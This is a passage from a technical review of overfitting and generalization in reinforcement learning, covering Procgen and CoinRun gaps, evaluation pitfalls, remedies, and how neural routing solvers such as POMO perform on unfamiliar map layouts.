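| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

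The gap shrinks from 33 percentage points to zero, although the algorithm and the reward stay the same. The larger network does no better than the small one when trained on 100 levels but far better when trained on 4,000, so its design helped only once the training levels were varied enough.

CoinRun also gives some reason to doubt that the numerical reward causes overfitting. Its only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin, so an attempt either succeeds or fails. Apart from a slight preference for speed, the size of the reward adds almost nothing to a judgement of which attempt was better. The agents still overfitted badly, and training on more levels corrected it.

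Cobbe and colleagues found the same pattern in two harder games. In one, the agent sees only a small patch of the maze around it. With 1,000 training mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes. In the other game, the agent explores a large level to collect several coins. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on unlimited levels averaged 15.9 on new levels, more than the first group scored on levels it had practised thousands of times. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually makes the training score worse. Cobbe and colleagues think a larger set helped here because its easier levels teach skills that carry over to the harder ones.

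OpenAI's Procgen benchmark extended these experiments to 16 games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. In one experiment, the agents played the levels in a fixed order, as they would in a typical Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. Randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

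The protocol with 200 levels and 25 million steps is Procgen's easy setting. The hard setting uses 500 training levels and 200 million steps, and needs about eight times the computation. The easy setting became the usual choice. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it common practice, though *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes both settings as the standard protocol. The benchmark's designers picked 500 levels because agents begin to generalize near that number. The gap between training and test performance on Procgen is therefore large partly by design. It is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how much performance a policy would lose in another application.

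### How far to trust a gap

Both scores behind a generalization gap depend on test details that researchers often leave unstated. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, examined two of these details on eight Procgen games. The agents trained with PPO on 200 levels for 8 million steps, with six runs per game, three for each of two network designs.

One detail is whether the agent, when tested, samples from its probabilities for Procgen's 15 actions, as it does in training, or always takes the most probable one. The other is the baseline, which Keshari called the random floor and measured by scoring an agent that chose actions uniformly at random on the same levels. The table gives average returns on new levels, and its last column gives the generalization gap with sampled actions.

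| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Greedy actions | Gap (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

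In Miner, the same networks on the same levels score five times the floor with sampled actions and half the floor with greedy ones. All six runs show this reversal. In FruitBot the greedy rule is better in all six runs, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other. (The greedy rule usually does better in routing, too.)

A greedy policy can score below chance by getting stuck. If its most probable action has no effect, the screen stays the same and the policy picks that action again, like the agent in Ghosh and colleagues' example that keeps answering "shirt". Keshari considers this explanation plausible but hasn't isolated it. Another possible cause is that several of the 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, three actions move the agent left, so the probability of going left is split three ways and another action can have the highest probability. Keshari tested this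 by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The greedy score in Miner fell slightly, to 0.47, which is evidence against this second explanation.

Heist, a maze game with locked doors, shows why scores should be compared with random play. Each level gives a return of either 10 or 0, so average returns convert directly to completion rates. On new levels, the sampled policy completed about 29%, random play 32% and the greedy policy 5%. Keshari then trained further agents for 25 million steps. Their sampled return on the training levels reached 6.94, nearly twice that of random play, but their return on new levels was 3.00, still no better than chance. All their measurable improvement was therefore specific to the training levels. By contrast, the greedy returns after 8 million steps differed by 0.71 between training and new levels, but this gap reveals very little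 about generalization because both returns were below chance.

A small gap can be equally uninformative. In CoinRun the gap is only 0.02, but these agents scored just 5.74 on their training levels. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard network trained for 25 million steps scored 9.78 on training levels and 8.92 on new ones. Its gap of 0.86 is much larger, but its scores are much higher on both sets of levels.

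Keshari found that spread-out action probabilities are not a reliable reason to distrust a policy. Depending on the game, between 32% and 66% of the spread was over actions with identical effects. The study's cut-offs would also flag the policy for Miner, where the sampled policy performs far above chance.

Keshari read the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to see how they run their tests. Eleven test on new levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with methods like PPO. In nine, the code that runs the test gives no sign that sampling was a deliberate choice. Six report a running average collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy, instead of testing the final one. But none uses different procedures for training and new levels. The audit therefore gives no reason to think the published gaps are wrong, but it does give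 a reason not to compare them with gaps from greedy tests.

Keshari's own agents were weak, averaging 0.19 on new levels after 8 million steps. On the original benchmark's scale, 0 is roughly the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen, and 1 is close to the best possible. The agents trained for a third of the usual number of steps, with 16 parallel copies of the game instead of the standard 64, and without the usual reward rescaling. Better-trained policies often put more probability on a single action, so the choice between sampled and greedy actions should matter less for them. The longer runs used 256 parallel copies, so they differ from the short runs in both length and number of copies.

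Random play is also a very weak baseline. A policy trained without seeing the screen scores about 1.5 in Dodgeball, so Keshari's agents, at 1.09, beat random play but not that policy. With so few runs, the choice of test levels can also determine whether a difference is statistically significant. When Keshari compared the two network designs on new Heist levels, the *p*-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on the levels sampled.

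### Remedies and their effects

Training on more varied levels has the largest and most consistent effect in these experiments. In CoinRun, increasing the number of training levels from 500 to 4,000 raised the share of new levels that the larger network solved from 80% to 96%. This approach requires a level generator or many handmade levels.

A related approach chooses which levels the agent plays. Prioritized Level Replay, one of the methods whose code Keshari audited, keeps a fixed set of levels and returns more often to those where the agent's value estimates have the largest errors. *Illuminating Generalization* used a simpler scheme that generates new levels with a difficulty between 0 and 1. Difficulty starts at 0, rises by 0.01 after each win and falls by 0.01 after each loss.

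The scheme worked very well in Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers. Agents trained with adjustable difficulty won 57% of the hardest levels, while agents trained only on those levels never learned to win. In Boulderdash, a game about collecting gems under falling rocks, the agents trained with adjustable difficulty stopped winning at a difficulty of about 0.2, so they never practised on hard levels. They scored 4.9 on the hardest levels, against 8.3 for agents trained on those levels from the start.

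Cobbe and colleagues tried several standard techniques for reducing overfitting, using 500 CoinRun levels:

- **L2 regularisation** penalises large weights. It clearly reduced the gap.
- **Dropout** switches off random parts of the network during training. It also reduced the gap, but by less.
- **Data augmentation** alters the training images, in this case by covering random rectangles with random colours. It significantly improved scores on new levels.
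- **Batch normalisation** rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from the current batch of data. It gave a significant improvement too.
- **Added randomness** either replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. Each version helped more than any other technique on the list.

Combining L2 regularisation, data augmentation and batch normalisation worked only slightly better than using one of them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that these techniques may all address similar causes of overfitting. The agents with added randomness trained for twice as long as those with L2 regularisation, so the comparison between them isn't entirely even.

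Randomness helped in CoinRun, but sticky actions did not help in the mazes, perhaps because they are a different kind of randomness. A sticky action repeats what the agent just chose to do, so it seldom takes the agent anywhere new. A random action can put the agent in a situation it would otherwise have avoided, and Weltevrede and colleagues' work on exploration suggests that this is what helps. This explanation is only a guess, because the two results come from different games and different agents.

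Larger networks also helped. In Procgen, widening the standard network improved scores on new levels, and the smallest architecture tested almost completely failed to train. Zhang and colleagues found that larger convolutional networks memorised random mazes better than smaller ones but still generalised well on normal mazes. Shrinking the network would therefore be a poor way to prevent memorisation in these games.

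#### Networks that ignore part of the screen

Some designs try to remove irrelevant input before the policy can depend on it, for example by training a second network to hide unimportant pixels. Horsch and colleagues point out that this second network can overfit too, because it takes the whole screen as input, and that it may hide the wrong things on a new level. In their tests on ten Procgen games, adding such a network to an attention-based policy raised the average score on new levels in four games and lowered it in six, often by small amounts.

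Their alternative limits the flow of information inside the policy network. The network divides the screen into patches and passes information between them through several layers of attention, which computes how much each patch should draw on each other patch. Each connection has a switch that can turn it off, and in the first layer each switch depends only on the two patches it connects. An extra term in the training objective pushes the share of open paths from the screen to the decision towards a target, usually 5%. The decision therefore depends on little of the screen, and because the switches also depend on little of it, they are more likely to work on a new level.

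| Game | Standard network: training / new levels | Attention, no switches: training / new levels | Attention with switches: training / new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 6.90 / 2.19 | 5.33 / 3.85 | 13.24 / 10.95 |
| BigFish | 9.73 / 2.35 | 14.42 / 11.32 | 26.51 / 21.61 |
| Maze | 9.26 / 4.69 | 5.78 / 4.88 | 9.77 / 5.41 |
| Heist | 7.41 / 1.98 | 6.46 / 2.62 | 8.36 / 4.12 |
| CoinRun | 9.78 / 8.92 | 9.68 / 8.42 | 9.51 / 8.84 |

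In Dodgeball, the attention network with switches has five times the standard network's return on new levels, and half the gap between training and new levels. But much of the improvement is better play on all levels. Adding the switches to the attention network raised returns on both training and new levels, and widened the gap from 1.5 to 2.3. It also raised the share of the training return that carries over to new levels from 72% to 83%, which is the better sign that the switches reduce overfitting.

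In Maze, the agent needs to see most of the screen, but almost half of the training return is still lost on new levels. In Heist, the standard network scores 1.98, below the 3.15 Keshari reports for random play. With the switches, the score is 4.12, which means the agent solves about 41% of new levels, compared with 32% for random play. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test levels, but it suggests that even the best of these agents has learned little about Heist that carries over to new levels.

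Generalization also depends on what the agent observes. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained models to predict the result of each move in one room of a four-room grid, then tested them in the other rooms. Models that saw only the distances to nearby obstacles generalized much better than models that saw the agent's coordinates, which made larger errors in the other rooms. The distances suit this test because they don't depend on which room the agent is in. In a realistic task, it is rarely obvious in advance which inputs will stay meaningful.

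### How far broad training carries over

In simulated robotics, the usual form of broad training is domain randomisation, in which the agent practises under many physical conditions without being told which one it is in. A recent paper, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, measures where this works. Each agent trained under 20 conditions, which varied in properties such as limb length or gravity. The experimenters then tested it under those conditions, 20 new ones from the same range and 20 from outside the range, and combined the results into a score from roughly 0 to 1.

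| Agent | Tasks where one policy suits all conditions | Tasks where conditions need different actions |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, no memory | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Told the condition | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Has memory, not told the condition | 0.73 | 0.73 |

When one policy could handle every condition, agents trained with domain randomisation did as well as agents that were given the condition. This is good evidence that varied training can produce behaviour that works beyond the training conditions. Domain randomisation failed when conditions called for different actions, as with the reversed motors described earlier, but giving the agents memory fixed most of the problem. In each task, the robot, goal and reward stayed the same, and the new conditions changed only quantities that had already varied in training.

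Routing belongs in the middle column because a perfect planner would do well on both uniform and clustered maps. A bigger concern for a routing solver is that all its training maps come from one generator. *Illuminating Generalization* measured this limitation in games by training agents on generated levels and testing them on levels designed by people.

Results varied greatly between games. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while dodging bullets, an agent trained on the hardest generated levels earned 63% of the maximum score on such levels and between 45% and 76% on the human-designed ones. This result comes from a single run. In Frogs, the agents that won 57% of the hardest generated levels won none of the five human-designed ones. These agents had seen a new level in every episode, so they had clearly overfitted to the distribution of generated levels.

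In Zelda, one group of agents trained on four human-designed levels and three other groups trained on an endless supply of generated levels, all for 60 million steps. On new generated levels, the best of the three groups trained on generated levels scored 4.28, and the group trained on human-designed levels scored 2.37. On a fifth human-designed level, which no group had seen, the group trained on human-designed levels scored 1.91 despite having trained on only four levels, and the best of the other three scored 0.96.

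## Neural routing solvers on unseen kinds of problem

POMO, Kwon and colleagues' routing solver, trains on generated maps, much as some of the Zelda agents trained on generated levels. Researchers have tested it on so many other kinds of map that it shows most clearly how much performance a routing solver loses outside its training distribution.

### From coordinates to a tour

POMO uses the Attention Model, the network from *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*. The network has an encoder, which runs once per map, and a decoder, which runs once per stop.

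The encoder first multiplies each city's two coordinates by a learned matrix to get a list of 128 numbers, the city's embedding. At this point an embedding depends only on where its own city lies. Attention layers then mix in information about the other cities. In each layer, every city $i$ produces a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are learned linear functions of its embedding, and then collects a weighted average of all the values:

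$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{16})}{\sum_l\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{16})}$$

The layer computes eight of these averages in parallel, each with its own matrices and with queries and keys of 16 numbers. It adds the result to the city's embedding and rescales the sum (normalization). It then passes the embedding through a small feed-forward network, adds the output to the embedding, and rescales again. The original network has three such layers, and the version of POMO that Yi and colleagues use has six. The order of the cities in the input makes no difference.

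From here on the embeddings stay fixed. To choose the next stop, the decoder combines the average of all the embeddings with those of the first and the latest city. It can ignore the rest of the route so far, because the remaining problem is to get from the latest city through the unvisited ones and back to the first. An attention step over the unvisited cities turns this combination into a single query $q$, and each unvisited city $j$ then gets a score and a probability:

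$$u_j=10\tanh\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{128}}\right),\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_{l\ \text{unvisited}}e^{u_l}}$$

For the CVRP, the input also includes each customer's demand as a share of the vehicle's capacity, and the program rules out customers whose demand exceeds the space left in the vehicle.

In the original Attention Model, the network also picks the first city. POMO instead starts a tour from every city, since a loop can begin equally well at any of them. It trains by REINFORCE with the group-mean baseline, on 64 new uniform maps at a time, which makes 6,400 tours when each map has 100 cities. In testing, POMO builds a greedy tour from every city on eight versions of the map: the original and seven rotated or reflected copies, which have different coordinates but the same best tour. On uniform maps of 100 cities, the shortest of the resulting 800 tours is on average 0.14%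 longer than the optimum.

### What changes on an unfamiliar map

POMO can produce a tour for any map, because this procedure doesn't require 100 cities or a uniform layout, but the distances between cities may differ from those in training. In an optimal tour of 100 uniformly distributed cities, consecutive cities are 0.078 apart on average. The average is 0.043 on the 300-city uniform maps that Zhou and colleagues use, and 0.019 on their most tightly clustered 300-city maps. Two cities 0.05 apart are close neighbours on a training map, but may be several stops apart in a tour of a clustered map. In training, the network rarely had to distinguish cities much closer together than that.

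More cities also dilute attention. Suppose one neighbour's score in an attention layer is 5 higher than that of every other city. With 100 cities, this neighbour gets 60% of the weight. With 1,000 it gets 13%, and the rest goes to cities that matter less. Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019) saw a possible sign of this in *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem*. On maps larger than those in training, sampling hundreds of tours from the decoder and keeping the best gave worse results than a single greedy tour. They suspect that the decoder's probabilities had become almost even.

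Normalization can tie a network to its training maps more directly. Standard batch normalisation rescales signals with averages that it stored during training. Joshi, Cappart and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization*, trained networks on maps of 20 to 50 cities and tested them on up to 200. Networks with stored averages did worse on the larger maps than networks with no normalization at all. Computing the averages afresh from the test maps, or rescaling each city's embedding separately, worked better. (POMO computes its averages from the map in front of it, so it avoids this particular problem.)

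*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct account of what POMO learns. It groups the cities on a map into onion layers. The outermost cities form the first layer, the outermost of the remaining cities form the second, and so on inwards. POMO sweeps clockwise around its starting city while moving back and forth between outer and inner layers. The original Attention Model does the same, but anticlockwise. A tour is equally long in both directions, so something in training other than the reward must have determined this difference.

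On uniform maps the sweep works well enough. On clustered maps it makes the solver leave a cluster before finishing it and return later, which adds long trips between clusters. Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on clustered maps, with the same reward and network. The retrained solver swept in and out within one cluster before moving to the next, and its tours improved on all seven kinds of map in the test, including uniform ones. The test maps had 500 cities and the training maps only 100, so the results don't separate the effect of layout from the effect of size.

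Askari and colleagues contrast POMO with LEHD, a solver that learns from optimal tours. LEHD has one encoder layer and six decoder layers, so it repeats most of its computation at every stop. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict a solver's later choices from its internal signals. For LEHD, the classifiers identified the city two stops ahead about 80% of the time, but accuracy dropped sharply for POMO. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the decoder's information about the starting city with information about a city in a very different direction. LEHD often visited the remaining cities in roughly the reverse order, as it should if the tour must end somewhere else, while POMO's order hardly changed.

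### The standard test maps

Bi, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Models for Vehicle Routing Problems via Knowledge Distillation*, set the pattern for many later tests of unfamiliar layouts. They train on three kinds of map: uniform, clustered, and a mixture of the two. They test on four others, which all start from scattered cities and rearrange some of them:

- Explosion pushes cities away from a random point and leaves a hole.
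- Implosion pulls cities towards a random point.
- Expansion pushes cities away from a line.
- Grid moves the cities inside a box onto a regular lattice.

These are fairly mild changes. Yi and colleagues tested POMO on maps of 100 cities and found an optimality gap of 0.88% on uniform maps, the kind it had trained on. The gap was 1.30% on both expansion and implosion maps, 1.28% on grids and 0.77% on explosion maps. Clusters and stripes were much harder, with gaps of 3.89% and 2.99%. A solver can therefore do well on all four standard test layouts and still have overfitted to uniform maps. Pan and colleagues also take the layouts for their zero-shot test from Bi and colleagues.

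In another CVRP test, Yi and colleagues varied only the vehicle's capacity. An average customer's demand fills a quarter of a vehicle with a capacity of 20, but only 2% of one with a capacity of 250. Across the new capacities, POMO's routes were on average 8.34% longer than the reference routes, which LKH3 produced with a limited number of attempts. This was about the same as the 8.30% on stripes, POMO's worst layout. On uniform maps with the usual capacity, POMO's routes were 0.93% shorter than the reference routes.

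Researchers also test solvers on two public libraries. TSPLIB collects travelling salesperson problems from many sources, including tours of 532 American cities and of 127 beer gardens around Augsburg. CVRPLIB does the same for vehicle routing. Its most widely used part, Set X, is computer-generated, but its designers varied the customers' layout and demands and the depot's position.

In Pan and colleagues' tests, POMO had a gap of 0.15% on uniform maps of 100 cities, 3.07% on TSPLIB maps with up to 200 cities, and 13.35% on TSPLIB maps with between 200 and 1,002 cities. For vehicle routing, the gap was 1.76% on uniform maps, 5.26% on the smaller problems in Set X and 11.82% on the larger ones. The larger library problems differ from the training maps in both size and layout, so these figures don't show how much each contributes to the gap. Zhou and colleagues' tests with a published copy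 of POMO better isolate the effect of layout. On 300-city maps, its gap was 6.70% with a uniform layout and 16.04% with tight clusters.

### Losing to simple rules

To judge whether training a solver was worthwhile, it is better to compare the solver with a rule that needs no training, since an optimality gap doesn't show this. One such rule is nearest neighbour, which always goes to the closest unvisited city. Another is random insertion, which takes the cities in random order and puts each one into the growing tour where it adds the least distance.

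In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared both rules with published solvers on 228 TSP and 110 CVRP problems, most from public libraries. All the solvers had trained on uniform maps. Where several trained copies of a solver were available, they used the one that did best. The table shows average gaps for five solvers that build one greedy solution stop by stop.

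| Method | Training | TSP, under 1,000 cities | TSP, 1,000 to 10,000 | CVRP, under 1,000 customers | CVRP, 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | None | 25.3% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 15.2% |
| Random insertion | None | 10.6% | 15.3% | 75.0% | Solved none |
| BQ | Supervised | 5.0% | 19.0% | 8.9% | 20.3% |
| LEHD | Supervised | 4.9% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 19.2% |
| ELG | Reward | 6.1% | 18.1% | 8.0% | 18.5% |
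| INViT | Reward | 7.9% | 12.1% | 13.2% | 19.0% |
| L2R | Reward | 5.9% | 9.2% | 8.2% | 11.6% |

Below 1,000 stops, all five solvers beat both rules. Above that, BQ, LEHD and ELG lose to random insertion on the TSP, and every solver in the table except L2R loses to the nearest-neighbour rule on the CVRP. Random insertion took about a twentieth of a second per problem in the middle size range of the TSP, while LEHD took over a minute. (Random insertion did very badly on vehicle routing, where it solved only 36 of the 99 smaller problems.)

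The averages cover only the problems that a method solved, meaning that it didn't run out of memory or time and its gap stayed below 100%. This makes solvers that fail often look better than they are. BQ solved 92 of the 109 TSP problems in the middle range but only four of the 50 larger ones, with a gap of 52% on those four. The last column is weak evidence because it covers only five problems.

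Ba and colleagues think the poor results probably come from overfitting to a narrow training distribution, not from a basic limit of neural solvers. Their comparison doesn't test this. The solvers fall behind mainly on the largest problems, so the number of stops may matter more than the layout. The survey shows that the poor results aren't limited to one training method. BQ and LEHD learned from solved examples, without a reward, but they do worse than the simple rules in the same cases as ELG.

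### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

If the numerical reward caused the overfitting, a solver trained without it should perform better on unfamiliar maps. Joshi, Laurent and Bresson tested this across problem sizes. They trained one copy of the Attention Model with REINFORCE and another by imitation, to predict the next city of the optimal tour at each step. All the maps had uniformly distributed cities, and the table gives average optimality gaps on new maps. Beam search keeps the 1,280 most probable partial tours at each step.

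| Cities in training → in testing | Supervised, greedy | Reward-trained, greedy | Supervised, beam search | Reward-trained, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 20 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20 → 100 | 32.3% | 15.2% | 27.9% | 18.0% |
| 50 → 100 | 9.7% | 5.3% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 100 → 20 | 48.7% | 13.9% | 8.0% | 2.4% |

In the first two rows, the copies trained on 20 cities are equally good on new maps of that size, but on 100 cities the supervised copy's greedy gap is twice as large. The reward-based explanation predicts the opposite. The result also held when the experimenters replaced the encoder and when they used a critic as the baseline.

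The two copies differed in more than the reward. The supervised copy trained on the same million maps 100 times, because each map needed an optimal tour from an exact solver, while the reward-trained copy got new maps throughout. The supervised copy also always continued from the optimal partial tour, even after a wrong prediction, so it never had to recover from its own mistakes during training.

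A later paper by Joshi, Cappart and colleagues reached a more qualified answer. They trained on 20 to 50 cities and gave both methods 12.8 million training examples, though the supervised examples still included repeats. Reward training did better with greedy tours, on both the training sizes and larger maps, while supervised training did better with beam search or several sampled tours. Their explanation is that training against a greedy baseline makes the network put most of the probability on one next move, which suits a single greedy tour, whereas imitation leaves the probabilities more spread out, so a search has more good alternatives to find. As with the greedy and sampled actions in Keshari's Procgen tests, which policy looks better can depend on the test procedure.

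They then doubled the size of the networks and trained them on ten times as many examples. The reward-trained network kept improving on maps of 100 cities, which were beyond its training range. The supervised network eventually stopped improving, which they attribute to its fixed set of 1.28 million solved maps.

Both papers changed only the number of cities. Pan and colleagues tested solvers from several research groups on the two libraries, which is the nearest thing to a comparison on unfamiliar layouts. Omni-POMO is Zhou and colleagues' version of POMO, trained on many kinds of map.

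| Solver | Training | TSPLIB, up to 200 cities | TSPLIB, 200 to 1,002 | CVRPLIB Set X, up to 200 customers | CVRPLIB Set X, 200 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | Reward | 3.07% | 13.35% | 5.26% | 11.82% |
| Omni-POMO | Reward | 1.74% | 7.47% | 5.04% | 6.95% |
| ELG | Reward | 1.12% | 5.90% | 4.51% | 6.46% |
| BQ | Supervised | 1.62% | 2.39% | 10.60% | 10.97% |
| LEHD | Supervised | 2.03% | 3.12% | 11.11% | 12.73% |
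| DIFUSCO | Supervised | 1.84% | 10.83% | Not tested | Not tested |

Supervised solvers have the smallest gaps on the larger TSPLIB maps, and reward-trained solvers have the smallest gaps on CVRPLIB. If the reward were the main cause of the gaps, the same kind of training should have larger gaps in both libraries.

Differences in design explain the TSPLIB results better than supervised training does. BQ and LEHD reprocess the remaining cities at every stop, so they train on problems of every size from 100 cities down to a handful, and they can update their representation of the map as the tour grows. POMO and ELG fix their main embeddings at the start. DIFUSCO is also supervised, but it predicts all the connections of a tour together instead of working stop by stop, and its gap on the larger maps is close to POMO's.

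This explanation also has a weakness, since the same design didn't help BQ and LEHD on CVRPLIB. One possible reason is the quality of their training examples. Optimal solutions are much harder to get for vehicle routing, and Pan and colleagues warn that supervised solvers can learn the flaws in the solutions they imitate. The table contains no reward-trained solver with LEHD's design and no supervised version of POMO, so we can't tell from it how much each difference contributes.

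### Training on more kinds of map

Keeping the reward and changing the training maps tests the reward's role more directly. Zhou and colleagues did this by retraining POMO on 341 tasks, each combining a size and a layout. Sizes ranged from 50 to 200 cities, and the cities were either spread uniformly or grouped into clusters that varied in number and width. The second column below gives the gaps for the published POMO, which was trained only on uniform maps of 100 cities, and the third gives those for the retrained version.

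| Test maps | POMO, uniform training | POMO, 341 tasks | Meta-learning, 341 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, 200 cities, new cluster setting | 6.67% | 2.56% | 2.71% |
| TSP, 200 cities, explosion | 2.35% | 1.85% | 1.86% |
| TSP, 300 cities, tight clusters | 16.04% | 3.46% | 2.75% |
| CVRP, 200 customers, explosion | 5.69% | 3.49% | 3.21% |
| CVRP, 300 customers, uniform | 12.32% | 5.74% | 4.10% |

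On the tightly clustered maps, the gap falls from 16.04% to 3.46% with the same type of network and the same reward, which is strong evidence against the reward alone causing the loss. But the retrained solver's training included tightly clustered maps, although smaller ones. It did not include explosion maps, and the TSP gap on those fell by only half a percentage point, although that gap was smaller to begin with.

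The last column adds Zhou and colleagues' main proposal, a form of meta-learning, which means training a network so that it adapts quickly to a new task. Each round starts from a shared set of weights $\theta_0$. The program picks a task $\mathcal{T}_i$ and takes one ordinary training step on it, which gives adjusted weights $\theta_i$. It then measures the adjusted network on new maps $x$ from the same task and changes the shared weights so that the network would have done better after the step. The shared weights therefore minimise

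$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}_i}\big[L(\theta_i\mid x)\big],\qquad \theta_i=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta_0)$$

where $L$ is the expected tour length, $L_i$ is its average over a batch of maps from the task, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. Working out how $\theta_0$ affects the result of a training step is expensive, so the program does this exactly only for the first fifth of the training and then switches to an approximation. A scheduler raises the number of cities from 50 to 200 over the course of training and picks the layouts with the largest gaps more often.

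Most of the improvement in the table comes from the varied maps. Meta-learning adds less, but its contribution grows as the test problems move further from the training range. On explosion maps with 1,000 customers, retraining alone left a gap of 21.73%. Adding the scheduler reduced it to 19.03%, adding meta-learning without the scheduler reduced it to 15.39%, and adding both reduced it to 14.15%. One round of extra training on 1,000 maps of the new kind reduced the gap further to 10.45%, though that is no longer zero-shot transfer.

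Bi and colleagues combine several kinds of map in another way, called distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of others. They first train three teachers, one on uniform maps, one on clustered maps and one on the mixture. A smaller student network then works with one teacher at a time. It builds its own tours on maps of that teacher's kind, and its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

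The first is the usual REINFORCE loss, so the student still learns from tour lengths. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. During training, the program increasingly picks the kinds of map on which the student is doing badly. The student's embeddings have 64 numbers instead of 128, and its network is about 60% smaller than its teachers' networks.

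Yi and colleagues tested the published student on 100-city maps. On clustered maps, its gap was 1.12%, against 3.89% for POMO. On uniform maps, which POMO specialises in, the student's gap was 1.02%, slightly worse than POMO's 0.88%. The student is therefore about equally good on both kinds. Its training included clustered maps, so this is not evidence that distillation helps with unseen layouts. On striped maps, which its training did not include, the student's gap was 1.35%, less than half of POMO's.

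Distillation did not help with changes in problem size. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on uniform problems with 300 customers, the published distilled student model had a gap of 19.17%, compared with 12.32% for the published POMO. When they applied distillation to their own 341 tasks, it did worse on the TSP than retraining POMO on those tasks. They suggest that distillation needs a good teacher for every task, which is impractical with so many tasks.

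### Changing the network instead

Varied training maps help most when someone can guess what the test maps will look like. Two other remedies keep the uniform training maps and change the network.

ELG, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a second, local policy to a POMO-style solver. The local policy takes as input only the nearest unvisited cities, described by their distance and direction from the current one. ELG adds the local policy's scores to the main network's before choosing the next stop. Once distances are rescaled, a small neighbourhood can look much the same on a clustered map as on a uniform one, so what the local policy learns is more likely to carry over. In Pan and colleagues' tests, ELG's average gap was 3.08% on TSPLIB and 6.03% on CVRPLIB, compared with 7.45% and 10.37% for POMO. On very large maps, though, ELG was one of the solvers that did worse than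 random insertion.

Yi and colleagues' solver, MixRoute, makes a smaller change. It is POMO with different normalization layers. POMO uses instance normalisation (IN), which rescales each of the 128 signals using its average and spread over all the cities of one map. Layer normalisation (LN) instead rescales the signals of each city separately, and batch normalisation (BN) uses averages over many maps. Each of them discards different information about the map. MixRoute computes all three and mixes them:

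$$\tilde h_i=g_1\,\mathrm{IN}(h_i)+g_2\,\mathrm{LN}(h_i)+g_3\,\mathrm{BN}(h_i)$$

The weights $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ sum to one. A small learned gate sets them for each city from its embedding $h_i$ and the average embedding of the map, so the mixture can differ between a crowded map and a sparse one. Another learned number controls how much of the original embedding passes through unchanged.

MixRoute trained on 65 million uniform maps with 100 stops each. Yi and colleagues then tested it on 179 sets of unfamiliar problems of the same size: 54 for the TSP, 64 for the CVRP and 61 for vehicle routing with time windows, where each customer accepts deliveries only between certain hours. The sets cover nine families of layout as well as changes in demand, capacity and delivery times. The table compares the remedies on some of the TSP layouts.

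| Layout, 100 cities | POMO | ELG | Distilled POMO | MixRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.88% | 0.66% | 1.02% | 0.54% |
| Explosion | 0.77% | 0.57% | 0.84% | 0.45% |
| Grid | 1.28% | 1.12% | 1.43% | 0.93% |
| Stripes | 2.99% | 1.70% | 1.35% | 1.14% |
| Clusters | 3.89% | 2.45% | 1.12% | 2.12% |

MixRoute has the smallest gap in every row except the last. But it also beats POMO on uniform maps, so some of its advantage elsewhere comes from better routing in general. POMO's gap on clustered maps is 4.4 times its gap on uniform maps. The ratio is 3.9 for MixRoute and only 1.1 for the distilled solver. By this measure, the new layers did little to reduce overfitting to uniform maps.

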